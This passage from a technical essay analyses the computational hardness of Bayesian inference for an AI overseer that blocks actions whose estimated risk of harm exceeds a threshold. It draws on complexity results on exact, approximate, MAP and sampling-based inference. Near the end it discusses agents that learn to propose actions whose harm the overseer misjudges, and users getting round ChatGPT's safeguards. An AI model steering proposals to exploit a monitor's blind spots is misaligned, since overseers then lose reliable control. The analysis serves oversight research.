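If the final node had all the clause nodes as parents, its table would double in length with each extra clause. Cooper's construction therefore combines the clauses through a chain of intermediate nodes, each with only two parents. This keeps the translation polynomial.

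Each clause in the example rules out one of the eight combinations of a, b and c. The first fails when all three variables are false, the second when a and b are true and c is false, and the third when a is false and b and c are true. The other five combinations satisfy the formula, so the final node is true with probability 5/8, or 0.625.

Suppose the final node represents harm, which in the water network is a burst main. The variables a, b and c might be conditions such as a stuck valve, and each clause might list the conditions under which one of three safety devices fails. The main bursts only if all three fail. Harm has a probability above zero exactly when some combination of conditions satisfies every clause, so an algorithm that quickly computed the exact probability of harm in every network would also solve satisfiability quickly.

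These networks are not large. A formula with 300 variables and 1,260 clauses becomes a network of 2,819 nodes whose tables have 15,416 rows in total. The formula has about 4.2 clauses per variable, the ratio at which random formulas tend to be hardest, according to *Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability* (Littman, 1999).

But Cooper's proof is less of a problem for a guardrail than it looks. If exactly one combination of 300 fair coins leads to harm, the probability of harm is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which an overseer doesn't need to distinguish from zero. The results on counting and thresholds cover problems closer to the one a guardrail has to solve.

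### Counting and thresholds

Multiplying 0.625 by 8, the number of possible combinations, gives 5, the number that satisfy the formula. Exact inference can therefore be used to count solutions. Littman credits Dan Roth with the proof, published in 1996, that exact inference is #P-complete, which means that it is #P-hard and also belongs to #P.

The conference version, *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993), shows that counting satisfying assignments stays intractable even for very restricted formulas, such as monotone formulas, which contain no negations. Setting every variable to true always satisfies a monotone formula, so here too finding a dangerous case is easy, even though computing the probability of harm is hard.

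A guardrail only needs to determine whether the probability of harm exceeds the threshold, but this is about as hard as computing the probability exactly. The problem belongs to the class PP (probabilistic polynomial time), whose standard problem is to decide whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula. Littman explains that deciding whether a node in a Bayesian network takes a given value with at least a given probability is PP-complete.

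We can also find the exact probability by repeatedly asking whether it reaches a given threshold. In the example, the probability must be a multiple of 1/8. It is at least 4/8, less than 6/8, and at least 5/8, so three questions are enough to identify it as 5/8. With 300 fair coins, about 300 questions would be enough, so a fast test for every threshold would give a fast way to count.

Fixing the threshold in advance does not help for networks in general. Suppose a guardrail always uses 0.01, and someone wants to know whether the final node is true with a probability above 0.5. They add a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.02, and redefine harm as "the final node is true and the coin lands heads". The final node's probability is 0.625, so the probability of harm is now 0.02 × 0.625 = 0.0125. The guardrail blocks the action, which shows that the final node's probability is above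 0.5. Coins with other biases test other values above 0.01, and replacing "and" with "or" tests values below it.

One exception is when every variable is a fair coin and every clause is short. *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) gives an algorithm for any fixed maximum clause length and threshold that decides whether at least that fraction of assignments satisfies the formula. Its running time grows only linearly with the formula's length. This is possible partly because a clause with three different variables holds with probability 7/8. If 104 such clauses have no variables in common, the probability that they all hold is below one in a million, so the algorithm can answer "no" for any threshold of one in a million or more. If the formula has no large set of clauses without shared variables, then some small set of variables includes at least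 one from every clause, and the algorithm exploits that structure.

Small changes to the problem remove this exception. Akmal and Williams show that if clauses may have four variables, adding a single clause of unlimited length makes the problem PP-complete again. Even without the long clause, deciding whether *more than* half of the assignments satisfy the formula is NP-complete. A Bayesian network can include biased coins, and chains of its nodes can encode long clauses, so an overseer cannot rely on this exception unless its designers rule these out.

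Inference can also remain hard when the nodes use simple logic. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016) proves that inference is still PP-complete when the only logical operation is "and", or when it is only "or". In a network that uses only "and", questions about nodes being true are easy, because a true node forces all its parents to be true. Evidence that something did *not* happen can make inference hard, because the overseer can conclude from a false node only that at least one parent is false, and must then consider every way this could have happened.

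### Searching for the worst theory

An overseer that relies on a cautious theory must search for one as well as sum probabilities. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) distinguishes two such searches. The most probable explanation, or MPE, is the most probable setting of all the variables the overseer has not observed. The maximum a posteriori hypothesis, or MAP, is the most probable setting of a chosen subset of those variables, after summing over the rest.

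MPE and MAP can give different answers. Suppose a pipe has a 0.6 probability of being corroded, with the corrosion equally likely to be in any of ten places, and a 0.4 probability of being sound. MPE returns the sound pipe, because that single complete description has a probability of 0.4, while each complete description with corrosion has a probability of only 0.06. MAP, applied only to the pipe's condition, returns corrosion.

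The yes-or-no form of MPE, which asks whether any setting has a probability above a given number, is NP-complete. Shimony proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) that the search is NP-hard, although the title uses "MAP" for what Park and Darwiche call MPE. Computing the probability of a proposed complete setting takes one multiplication per node. Checking a proposed MAP setting also requires summing over all the remaining variables. Park and Darwiche prove that MAP is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that a guess-and-check procedure could solve in polynomial time if it could get the answer to any PP problem in a single step.

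Their proof uses E-MAJSAT, a problem that Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk introduced in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. The problem divides the variables of a formula into two groups and asks whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for more than half of the settings of the second. In the running example, the first group is a, and the second is b and c. If a is true, three of the four settings of b and c lead to harm. If a is false, only two do. So the answer is yes, with a set to true.

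This is very close to what a guardrail does. Suppose each setting of the first group is a theory, and the second group contains what the theory leaves open. The rule in Proposition 3.3 selects the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. By Bayes' rule, this product is proportional to the joint probability of the theory, the data and the harm. The rule is therefore a MAP search in which the overseer adds "harm occurs" to its evidence.

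The credible-set rule instead uses the highest harm probability among the theories in the set, but finding it is just as hard in the worst case. Suppose the overseer has no data yet, and the answers to k yes-or-no questions define 2ᵏ equally probable theories. The guarantee requires α to be below δ · 2⁻ᵏ, so the set contains every theory. Deciding whether any of them gives harm a probability above one half is then the same as solving E-MAJSAT.

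The comparison depends on having a great many theories. If the data leave only a few, the overseer can go through them one by one, and the remaining difficulty is computing the probability of harm under each. Park and Darwiche show that if the number of variables in the first group grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, the number of theories is polynomial, and MAP becomes a polynomial number of PP problems. If the number of variables in that group grows as any fixed positive power of the size, such as the square root, MAP remains NP^PP-complete.

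### Simple networks do not make the search easy

Inference is fast on some networks, such as polytrees, in which at most one route connects any two nodes if you ignore the directions of the arrows. But Park and Darwiche prove that MAP is still NP-complete on polytrees.

The three clauses above can also illustrate their proof. One node picks a clause at random. A chain of further nodes then goes through a, b and c in turn and tracks whether any of them makes the chosen clause true. Each setting of the three variables has probability 1/8, and given that setting, the probability that the chain's final node is true equals the fraction of clauses satisfied. The joint probability of the setting and a true final node is therefore 1/8 if the setting satisfies all three clauses, and 1/12 if it satisfies only two. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the best setting reaches 1/8. Computing this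 probability for one setting takes linear time, so the difficulty comes entirely from searching for the best setting.

Approximating the maximum is also hard. On polytrees, finding a value within a factor of 2^(n^ε) of the maximum is NP-hard for any fixed ε below 1, where n is the size of the problem. On Bayesian networks in general, guaranteeing any approximation factor is NP-hard. These results apply to the search for the maximum and don't cover approximating a single probability.

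Park and Darwiche also measured how much extra computation the search takes on random networks. The standard algorithm eliminates variables one at a time, building intermediate tables. For MAP, it must finish the sums before it starts maximizing, because reversing the order gives the wrong answer. In the example, summing over b and c and then choosing a gives 3/8, whereas choosing the best a separately for each setting of b and c gives 4/8, because it allows the theory to change with the details.

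Across 100 generated networks of 100 variables each, the largest intermediate table for ordinary inference had between about 4,000 and 520,000 entries. When the task was to maximize over a quarter of the variables, the largest table had between about 8 million and 34 billion entries. A designer who checks that a network is simple enough for ordinary inference therefore has to check separately that the overseer can do the maximization.

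Park and Darwiche then use local search, which starts from a guess and changes one variable at a time. It gave accurate answers in many of their experiments. But if it misses a theory when computing a guardrail's bound, any resulting error makes the bound too low.

Problems in a higher complexity class don't always take more work in practice. Littman tested one algorithm on 1,000 random formulas with 20 variables. At their hardest settings, pure counting problems took more work than E-MAJSAT problems, although E-MAJSAT belongs to the higher class. This is probably because a program looking for the best choice can sometimes skip the alternatives once it finds a good one, whereas a program computing an average usually has to examine both branches. An overseer might therefore spend more time evaluating theories than searching through them.

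### Learning the network

These results assume that the overseer already has its network. If it is unsure which variables affect which, each possible arrangement of arrows is a theory, and ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. In 1996 David Chickering showed that finding the arrangement with the highest Bayesian score is hard, even if no node has more than two parents. But his proof used a complicated prior and a single data record, so it did not rule out that more data would make the search easier.

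Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2012) removed most of that hope in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*. They show that finding the simplest network that can represent a distribution is NP-hard even when the learning algorithm can consult the true distribution directly, as if it had unlimited data. The task is still NP-hard if the algorithm can get the answer to any inference question in one step, and it also remains hard when no node may have more than three parents.

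The proof translates a problem about loops into a learning problem. The loop problem is to decide whether removing at most k arrows from a diagram of one-way arrows would break every loop. In the translated problem, each removed arrow adds 18 parameters to the learned network and each remaining arrow adds 16, on top of a fixed number of parameters. Finding the network with the fewest parameters therefore also finds the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every loop.

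The translation gives each arrow a variable that the learner never observes. Learning can be much easier without such complications. Chickering and colleagues note that a polynomial number of independence tests is enough if some network over the observed variables matches all the independence relationships in the distribution and has a known limit on the number of parents per variable. They consider such assumptions unlikely to hold in most real situations. A water network seems a good example, because its pipes are buried and its joints are unmonitored.

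More data may narrow the overseer's posterior to a few theories without making those theories easy to find. A credible set starts with the most probable theory, and if the theories are network structures, even finding that one can be intractable. An overseer that only averages over structures does not have to find the most probable one, so this result does not directly apply to it, but it still has to sum over an enormous number of structures.

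### Induction over all programs

Bengio suggests treating every computer program as a theory, with a prior of 2⁻ᴸ for a program of L bits. This resembles a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which weights every program by its length and keeps those that agree with the data. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is uncomputable, which is worse than intractable, because no program can calculate its predictions, however long it runs.

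No program can calculate the predictor's probabilities. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses it to calculate the probabilities of 0 and 1 as the next bit, outputs the less probable one, and repeats this forever. Suppose the second program is L bits long. It is one of the theories, so the predictor must give its output a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ, no matter how long the output gets. But each bit had a probability of at most one half, so the first N bits together have a probability of at most 2⁻ᴺ. This is a contradiction once N is greater than L.

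An approximation with a known error fails in the same way. If the calculated probabilities were always within 0.01 of the true ones, each bit would have a true probability of at most 0.51, and the product would still fall below 2⁻ᴸ. A computer can approach the ideal predictions by running more programs for longer, but there is no general method for determining how close it has come, which a harm bound requires.

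Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions using Solomonoff's predictor, is uncomputable for the same reason. Hutter also described a computable version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Its computation time grows exponentially with the maximum program length, and a limit of 100 bits already allows more than 10³⁰ programs.

### What each result assumes

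Except for the uncomputability of universal induction, each of these results depends on an unproved assumption. The table lists what would follow from a polynomial-time algorithm that worked on every instance.

| Problem | Difficulty | What a fast algorithm would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Is the probability of harm above zero? | NP-complete | P = NP |
| Does it exceed a given threshold? | PP-complete | P = PP, and therefore P = NP |
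| What is it exactly? | #P-complete | P = PP, and therefore P = NP |
| Most probable setting of all unobserved variables | NP-complete | P = NP |
| Most probable setting of some variables | NP^PP-complete | P = PP, and therefore P = NP |
| The same search on a polytree | NP-complete | P = NP |
| Simplest network, with unlimited data | NP-hard | P = NP |
| Prediction using all programs | Uncomputable | Not applicable, since no such algorithm can exist |

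The counting and threshold results rest on a safer assumption than the NP-completeness results. If P = NP, the NP-complete problems in the table would be tractable, but as far as anyone knows, computing exact probabilities could still be intractable. Huggins notes that a fast method for #P-complete problems would also give fast methods for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and extends far beyond it.

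Whether P equals NP is still unresolved, and none of the results in the table needs a stronger assumption than that the two differ.

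## Check whether approximate inference is feasible

A guardrail can tolerate some error, so one might work even though exact inference is hard. Approximate inference is tractable in some cases and intractable in others, depending mainly on whether the overseer has data to condition on and whether the permitted error is additive or relative.

### Simulation without data

If the overseer has a Bayesian network but no observations yet, it can estimate the probability of harm by forward sampling, which Max Henrion introduced in the 1980s as logic sampling. The program draws a random value for each node without parents, then for each node whose parents already have values, until every node has one. Each run produces one simulated history of the system, and the estimate is the fraction of runs in which harm occurs.

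Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed for an additive error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, N is about 18,400. N does not depend on the size of the network, which affects only the time each run takes. For the network of 2,819 nodes that encodes a formula with 300 variables, 18,400 runs take about 52 million random draws, which a laptop can do quickly. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Randomized Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference* (Chavez and Cooper, 1989) used a cruder bound, 1/(4δε²), which gives 50,000 runs for the same accuracy.

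This is consistent with the result that comparing a probability with a threshold is PP-complete, because the hard cases there are probabilities extremely close to the threshold. Sampling separates those poorly, since ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. With 300 fair coins, an error small enough to recover the exact count of harmful combinations would take more than 10¹⁸¹ runs. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* shows more generally that, without data, additive approximation is fast if the permitted error shrinks only polynomially as the network grows, and PP-hard if it shrinks exponentially, to below 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

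### Why data make approximation hard

This guarantee does not extend to conditional probabilities, including posteriors. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating conditional probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard for any additive error below 0.5. Always returning 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on every network.

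Their argument turns an estimator into a solver for satisfiability. It starts from Cooper's network for a formula. The data consist of a single observation, that the final node is true, which means that the formula holds. Take the earlier formula:

(a or b or c), (not a or not b or c), (a or not b or not c)

Five of the eight combinations satisfy it, and a is true in three of those five, so the probability that a is true given the observation is 0.6. An estimator with an error of up to 0.49 could return anything from 0.11 to 1.

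The solver sets the variable a to true if the estimate is above 0.5 and to false otherwise. If a has the same value in every satisfying combination, the correct probability is 0 (always false) or 1 (always true), and the estimate is on the same side of 0.5, so the solver chooses that value. If a is true in some satisfying combinations and false in others, either choice leaves at least one.

Suppose the estimator returns 0.2 for a, so the solver sets a to false. The solver replaces a's coin with this fixed value and runs the estimator for b, whose correct probability is now 0.5. If the estimator returns 0.9, the solver sets b to true. The correct probability for c is then 0, so the estimate is at most 0.49 and the solver sets c to false. The result satisfies all three clauses, although the first two estimates were each off by 0.4. A formula with 300 variables takes 300 estimates. If the formula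 has no solution, the estimates are meaningless, but checking the final combination reveals this.

Kwisthout notes that the theorem holds even for problems with only one observed node and at most three parents per node. Randomness does not help much either. Huggins explains that a fast randomized estimator would place all of NP inside RP, the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes". Most complexity theorists believe that RP equals P, so this would be almost as surprising as P = NP. These are worst-case results, but cryptography gives reasons to expect some distributions of problems to be hard on average too.

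Rejection sampling, the simplest way to condition on data, has the same problem. The program does forward sampling, discards every run that doesn't match the data, and measures how often harm occurs in the rest. The number of runs it needs is inversely proportional to the probability of the data. If the data are n readings that each behave like a fair coin, a run matches them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With thirty readings, about one run in a billion matches, so collecting 18,400 matching runs takes about 2 × 10¹³ attempts. In Cooper's network, a run matches only when the coins satisfy the formula, so the program is searching for a solution by random guessing.

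Likelihood weighting avoids discarding runs by fixing the observed nodes at their observed values, sampling the others, and weighting each run by the probability of the observed values given their parents. But this method can also take exponential time when the observations are rare, as Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*. If only one theory in a million explains the readings well, and all the theories are equally probable beforehand, the program will need about a million runs to draw that theory once. Until then, its estimate depends entirely on theories that explain the readings badly.

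### Relative error

Guaranteeing a bound on relative error is hard even without data. An estimate within a factor of two, or even a thousand, must be zero when the true probability is zero and positive otherwise. On Cooper's network, we could use such an estimate to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

Roth proved a stronger result. For a formula with n variables, approximating the number of satisfying assignments within a factor of 2^(n^(1−ε)) is NP-hard for every ε > 0. This holds even for monotone formulas, which always have at least one satisfying assignment, so the hardness does not depend on telling zero from a tiny number.

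Such a large error can still leave useful information, as an example shows. Suppose a main has many relief systems, each of which needs two particular valves to work, and the systems share valves. The main bursts if every system has at least one failed valve. Finding the largest set of valves that can be working when the main bursts is NP-hard.

Suppose we replace each of 100 valves with 10,000 copies and pair two copies whenever their original valves formed a system. Each harmful set of k working valves then corresponds to (2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ − 1)ᵏ harmful sets of copies. The original problem has at most 2¹⁰⁰ harmful sets, so if the largest had one more valve, the new total would be at least about 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as large. Even an estimate within a factor of 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ of the total would be enough to determine the size of the largest harmful set.

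The probabilities in this example are usually far too small to matter for a guardrail. Roth's theorem therefore does not rule out an algorithm that is accurate only for risks above one in a million. When there is no data to condition on, forward sampling is such an algorithm.

Some descriptions of harm also allow a fast estimate with a small relative error at any scale. One is a list of dangerous combinations of faults, with one combination per line. Exact counting is #P-hard for such lists because a case can fit more than one line. In 1983 Richard Karp and Michael Luby published a sampling method for them. The program picks a line with probability proportional to the number of cases that fit it, then picks one of those cases at random. It counts the draw only if no earlier line fits the case, so overlaps do not inflate the total. With 500 lines, at least one draw in 500 counts on average,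 and about 740,000 draws give a relative error of at most 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, however improbable the harm is. Conditioning on data can make the problem hard again.

### Thresholds of one in a million

An additive error of 0.01 is too large to check a threshold of one in a million, but an overseer can instead draw scenarios from the posterior predictive and allow the action only if none of them contains harm. If the true probability of harm were at least one in a million, the chance of drawing N samples without harm would be at most (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ, which falls below 5 per cent when N reaches about three million.

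Three million simulations may be feasible if each takes little compute and the overseer can sample from the posterior. If it has to use rejection sampling to match thirty fair-coin readings, it needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ runs. The test also blocks many acceptable actions. An action with a risk of one in two million, half the threshold, produces three million clean samples only about 22 per cent of the time.

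Estimating the risk takes more samples than this test. Dagum and Chavez use the zero-one estimator theorem, which shows that 4 ln(2/δ)/(pε²) samples are enough to estimate a probability p within a factor of 1 + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a risk of one in a million, a factor of two and δ = 0.05, this is about 15 million samples. But p is unknown, and the best lower bound a program can quickly compute is often around 2⁻ⁿ, which would make the number of samples exponential in n. A guardrail can largely avoid this problem by using its threshold in place of p, because it does not need accurate estimates of risks below the threshold.

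SAT solvers, which are programs that solve satisfiability problems, offer an alternative that requires an amount of computation that does not grow in proportion to 1/p. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) show that an exact threshold makes the problem about as hard as counting, even if the algorithm may occasionally err. They then relax the threshold. For a guardrail, this means the overseer must block any action at or above the threshold and allow any action below a quarter of it, but may do either in between.

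Suppose there are 300 fair coins and the threshold is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. An action whose probability of harm is exactly at the threshold is harmful in 2²⁸⁰ of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of coin flips. The overseer adds 280 random parity constraints, each requiring the number of heads in a random subset of the coins to be even or odd. Each constraint removes about half of the harmful combinations, so on average one survives. The SAT solver checks whether any do. At least one survives more than half the time if the probability of harm is at or above the threshold, but less than a quarter of the time if it is below a quarter of the threshold. The overseer can distinguish these two cases by repeating the test with new random constraints.

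Each call to the solver is an NP-complete problem, so the method can still take exponential time. But SAT solvers have improved greatly, and Chakraborty and colleagues report that related counting programs with error guarantees handle formulas with almost a million variables. These programs can also estimate the probability of harm given the data. They estimate the joint probability of the harm and the data, and the probability of the data alone, each within a known factor, then divide the first by the second. Huggins overstates the difficulty of relative approximation by calling it #P-complete. With a perfect SAT solver, a randomized algorithm could do it in polynomial time, but exact counting would probably still be intractable.

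### Networks without extreme probabilities

Dagum and Luby also found a large class of networks on which approximation is fast. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997) gives a variant of likelihood weighting that works when the network has no extreme conditional probabilities. The condition limits how much a node's parents can change the probability of each of its values. The network's local variance bound, B, is the largest ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that any node's table gives for the same value.

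Small probabilities are acceptable if the ratio of an outcome's highest probability to its lowest stays within a limit. If a valve sticks with probability one in a million when new and three in a million when old, the ratio is only 3. The ratio is infinite if an outcome is certain under some conditions and impossible under others, as with Cooper's clause nodes and most alarms, interlocks and computer programs. According to Kwisthout, however, the limit has to hold only for the observed nodes and the node being queried, so the rest of the network can be deterministic.

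The number of observed nodes must also be small. Likelihood weighting multiplies each run's weight by one probability from each observed node's table. With k observed nodes, the weights can therefore differ by a factor of up to Bᵏ, and the number of runs needed can grow in proportion. A sensor that is wrong one time in a hundred has a ratio of 99 (0.99 to 0.01). Three such sensors give a factor of nearly a million, and ten give about 10²⁰.

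Dagum and Luby proved that when the number of observations has no limit, even additive approximation is NP-hard for every B above 1. Many weak observations can amount to a strong one. For example, a hundred readings with a ratio of 1.1 each can together favour one explanation over another by a factor of about 14,000.

| Situation | Additive error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| No data | Fast | NP-hard |
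| Data, without restrictions | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Data whose probability is not small | Fast | NP-hard |
| Few observed nodes, no extreme probabilities in them or in the harm node | Fast | Fast |

Kwisthout lists approximation within a relative error, when the data are fairly probable, as an open case. But the data could be a coin toss unrelated to harm, and conditioning on it would leave the problem as hard as it was without data.

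A designer could try to meet the 1997 condition by adding noise to the harm node, so that every situation carries some risk. If the minimum is one in a thousand, a correct estimate of the model's risk can't fall below that, and a guardrail with a threshold of one in a million will block everything. If the minimum is one in ten million, the ratio can be as high as ten million, and the number of runs can grow by the same factor. The algorithm's running time is also polynomial in 1/ε, not in the number of correct digits, as *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) points out. High precision therefore takes a lot of computation even on suitable networks.

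### When Markov chains converge quickly

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the standard way to sample from a posterior without waiting for random runs to match the data. The program starts from any setting of the unobserved variables and repeatedly changes one of them at random. The probabilities of these changes are set so that, in the long run, the program visits each setting in proportion to its posterior probability. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time.

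Dagum and Chavez prove a limit on the mixing time for networks with weak dependencies. They give each node a number that measures how strongly its unobserved parents affect it, with 1 meaning no effect. The product of these numbers is the network's dependence value, and the running time of their algorithm grows with the fourth power of this value. If the value is at most polynomial in the number of nodes, the algorithm is fast, even for small probabilities. Exact inference on such networks is still NP-hard.

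The condition is hard to meet because the nodes' values are multiplied together. With 300 nodes at 1.1 each, the dependence value is about 2.6 × 10¹², and its fourth power is about 5 × 10⁴⁹. Observations help because a node whose parents are all observed contributes a factor of only 1. More data can therefore speed up this method, even though they slow down rejection sampling.

Dagum and Horvitz (1992), in *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning*, break up difficult networks by picking a few nodes that cause strong dependencies. They solve the problem separately for each combination of those nodes' values, then take a weighted average of the answers. Fixing k yes-or-no nodes creates 2ᵏ subproblems, so the method works only if a small number of nodes cause most of the difficulty.

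Other conditions also guarantee fast mixing. If the combined influence of all the other variables on any one variable stays below a fixed limit less than 1, a chain that updates one of n variables at a time needs about n log n steps. For continuous unknowns, suitable chains mix in polynomial time when the posterior is log-concave, which implies that it has a single peak. An overseer that must keep several competing theories will often have a posterior with several peaks, so this guarantee will often not apply.

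Proved bounds on mixing time can also be too large to use. Chavez and Cooper calculated that, on a network for intensive-care alarms, guaranteeing an additive error of 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence would take 1,332 samples of about 257 billion steps each. Guaranteeing a relative error of 10 per cent would take about 13 million samples, with the same number of steps each. In their experiments, the chain needed many thousands of steps to produce a good sample, far fewer than the guarantee required. Accuracy depended much more on the number of steps per sample than on the number of samples. A faster source of good samples would therefore help greatly, which is one reason to train a neural network to produce them.

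### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo suits an overseer whose data arrive over time. It keeps a population of possible explanations, called particles, and reweights them after each observation. It then resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping many with low ones. If the influence of the tracked system's past states fades quickly, a fixed number of particles can keep the error bounded over time. The pressure in a pipe may behave this way, but the correct theory of the pipe does not change from month to month, so errors about it can persist.

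In the water main example, an overseer could use 1,000 particles to track the three theories. After four months of normal readings, theory C, the cracked joint, has a posterior of about 0.0001, so most likely none of the particles represents it. If eight abnormal months follow, exact calculation raises theory C's posterior to about 0.06 and the average probability of harm to 0.056. An overseer with no particles for C estimates that probability at only 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, it allows an action that exact calculation would block.

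Adding MCMC steps can bring lost theories back, but only if the chain can reach them in a reasonable time.

### What convergence guarantees

Most MCMC methods come with a proof that their estimates converge to the correct answer as the number of steps goes to infinity. The proof rules out a permanent bias, but it doesn't limit the error after any particular number of steps. It therefore doesn't show that a method is feasible, since checking all 2³⁰⁰ combinations one by one would also reach the correct answer eventually.

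A chain can look stable long before it has converged. Suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and a sensor reports its state correctly except one time in a million. Neither the state nor the report has been observed, and the chain updates one at a time. If both start at "open", it takes about two million updates on average for both to reach "shut". After 100,000 updates there is a 95 per cent chance that this has not yet happened, and in that case almost nothing in the output shows that half of the probability is missing. Running several chains from different starting points can expose the problem, but only if one of them starts near the missing region.

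Chakraborty and colleagues' comparison excludes MCMC runs that stop before the proved mixing time, because such runs have no guaranteed error bound. They consider inference without error bounds inappropriate for uses such as diagnosing a life-threatening disease when the treatment is risky. The same objection applies to a harm bound, although an estimate without a guarantee could serve as a warning.

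Other methods give guaranteed bounds no matter when they stop. Santos, Shimony and Williams (1996), in *Sample-and-Accumulate Algorithms for Belief Updating in Bayes Networks*, use random search to find probable cases and add up their exact probabilities. They then assume that every unexamined case fits the data, and that all of these cases have the outcome in question (for the upper bound) or that none do (for the lower bound).

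In the water main example, suppose the overseer has examined theories A and B but not C, which has a prior of 0.2. The examined cases that fit one month of normal readings have a total probability of 0.52, and those that also lead to harm have a total of 0.0028. The upper bound is (0.0028 + 0.2)/(0.52 + 0.2), or about 0.28, and the lower bound is 0.0028/0.72, or about 0.004. The correct value, 0.027, lies between them, and the overseer didn't need to evaluate theory C to calculate either bound.

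This approach works best when a few cases hold most of the probability, whereas sampling tends to work best when the probabilities are nearly uniform. But finding the most probable cases is itself NP-hard, and a lower risk threshold requires examining more of them. To show that a risk is below one in a million, the overseer must examine enough cases that the rest have a total probability less than about a millionth of the probability of the data. If the data are thirty fair-coin readings, that limit is about 10⁻¹⁵.

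## Decide whether worst-case hardness applies to oversight

The worst-case theorems do not show that an overseer will ever encounter a hard network. Someone who accepts all the hardness results so far can still argue that hard questions are rare, that we can model any harm an AI system can plan, or that an overseer can refuse to approve whatever it cannot evaluate.

### Hard questions may be rare

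NP-complete problems are often easy in practice. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) noted that the instances that defeat known algorithms "may be extremely rare", and that many NP-complete problems have algorithms that are fast on average. The later success of SAT solvers supports this. Nearly all the questions that come up in running a water network might be easy.

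But the survey *Average-Case Complexity* points out that an algorithm can fail on every question of one kind and still count as efficient, if a random question is almost never of that kind. Suppose an overseer answered one in a million of last year's questions badly. If no question becomes more than 1,000 times as likely, the overseer will answer at most one in a thousand badly. But if the agent starts proposing only actions the overseer misjudges, every answer will be bad, and nobody could predict this from last year's record.

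Even an agent that isn't hostile will tend to find actions whose harm the overseer underestimates if training rewards it for getting proposals approved. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people, or other AI systems, may deliberately look for inputs that break a safety measure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that the distribution will shift.

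An agent with limited computing power might be unable to find hard questions even if they exist. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that for certain problems in NP, including a tiling problem, uniformly random instances are essentially as hard as any that an efficient program can generate. If those random instances are easy on average, then for every efficient way of generating NP questions, some efficient algorithm answers most of them. The agent's choice of questions therefore makes NP problems hard for the overseer only if some NP problems are already hard on average.

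### What depends on one-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes takes a moment, for example, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Most of cryptography needs one-way functions, but their existence is unproved, and proving it would prove that P differs from NP. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) still assume that one-way functions exist in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*.

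Impagliazzo and Levin showed that efficient programs can predict every efficiently generated sequence, on average, exactly when one-way functions do not exist. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) restates their result in a form close to the overseer's task. Given the output of an efficient simulator that runs on random bits, the task is to draw random bits that could have produced that output, with nearly the right probabilities. If the simulator is a theory of a water network, the random bits determine which valves stick and which joints crack, the output is the sensor readings, and the task is to sample from the posterior over hidden faults. Efficient algorithms can do this for every efficient simulator if and only if one-way functions do not exist, although strictly the equivalence concerns infinitely many input lengths, not all of them.

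So if cryptography is possible, Bayesian inference is hard for some simulators even on typical data. An overseer's own theories may or may not be among these simulators, and recent work on diffusion models and language models gives some evidence about whether they are.

### Conditioning a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It uses a neural network that has learned, for each noise level, which direction leads to more probable data. If the network is accurate, generating a sample takes polynomial time. Conditioning means sampling only images that fit a measurement, such as a blurred photograph or an incomplete medical scan.

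*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that conditioning can be intractable even when the model itself is fast and accurate. The measurements are weighted sums of the image's coordinates plus random noise. An algorithm succeeds if, for at least 90 per cent of measurements, it produces a sample close to a true posterior sample at least 90 per cent of the time. If one-way functions exist, there are distributions for which no polynomial-time algorithm can do even this.

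The proof uses a distribution built from a one-way function f. Each sample contains a random bit string s and the value f(s), so samples are easy to generate by choosing s first. But if the measurement reveals only f(s), a posterior sample has to contain a string that f maps to that value, and finding one means inverting f.

Gupta and colleagues also had to ensure that a network of reasonable size could learn this distribution. They round the values in the second half of each sample to a fine grid, and each bit of f(s) determines whether one value's grid is shifted by half a step. At high noise, the grids disappear and the coordinates look independent. At low noise, the first half of the sample reveals s, and the network can calculate f(s) from it. The network can therefore handle every noise level, so the difficulty comes only from conditioning. The result also covers sequential Monte Carlo,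 which in general needs more than polynomially many particles on these distributions.

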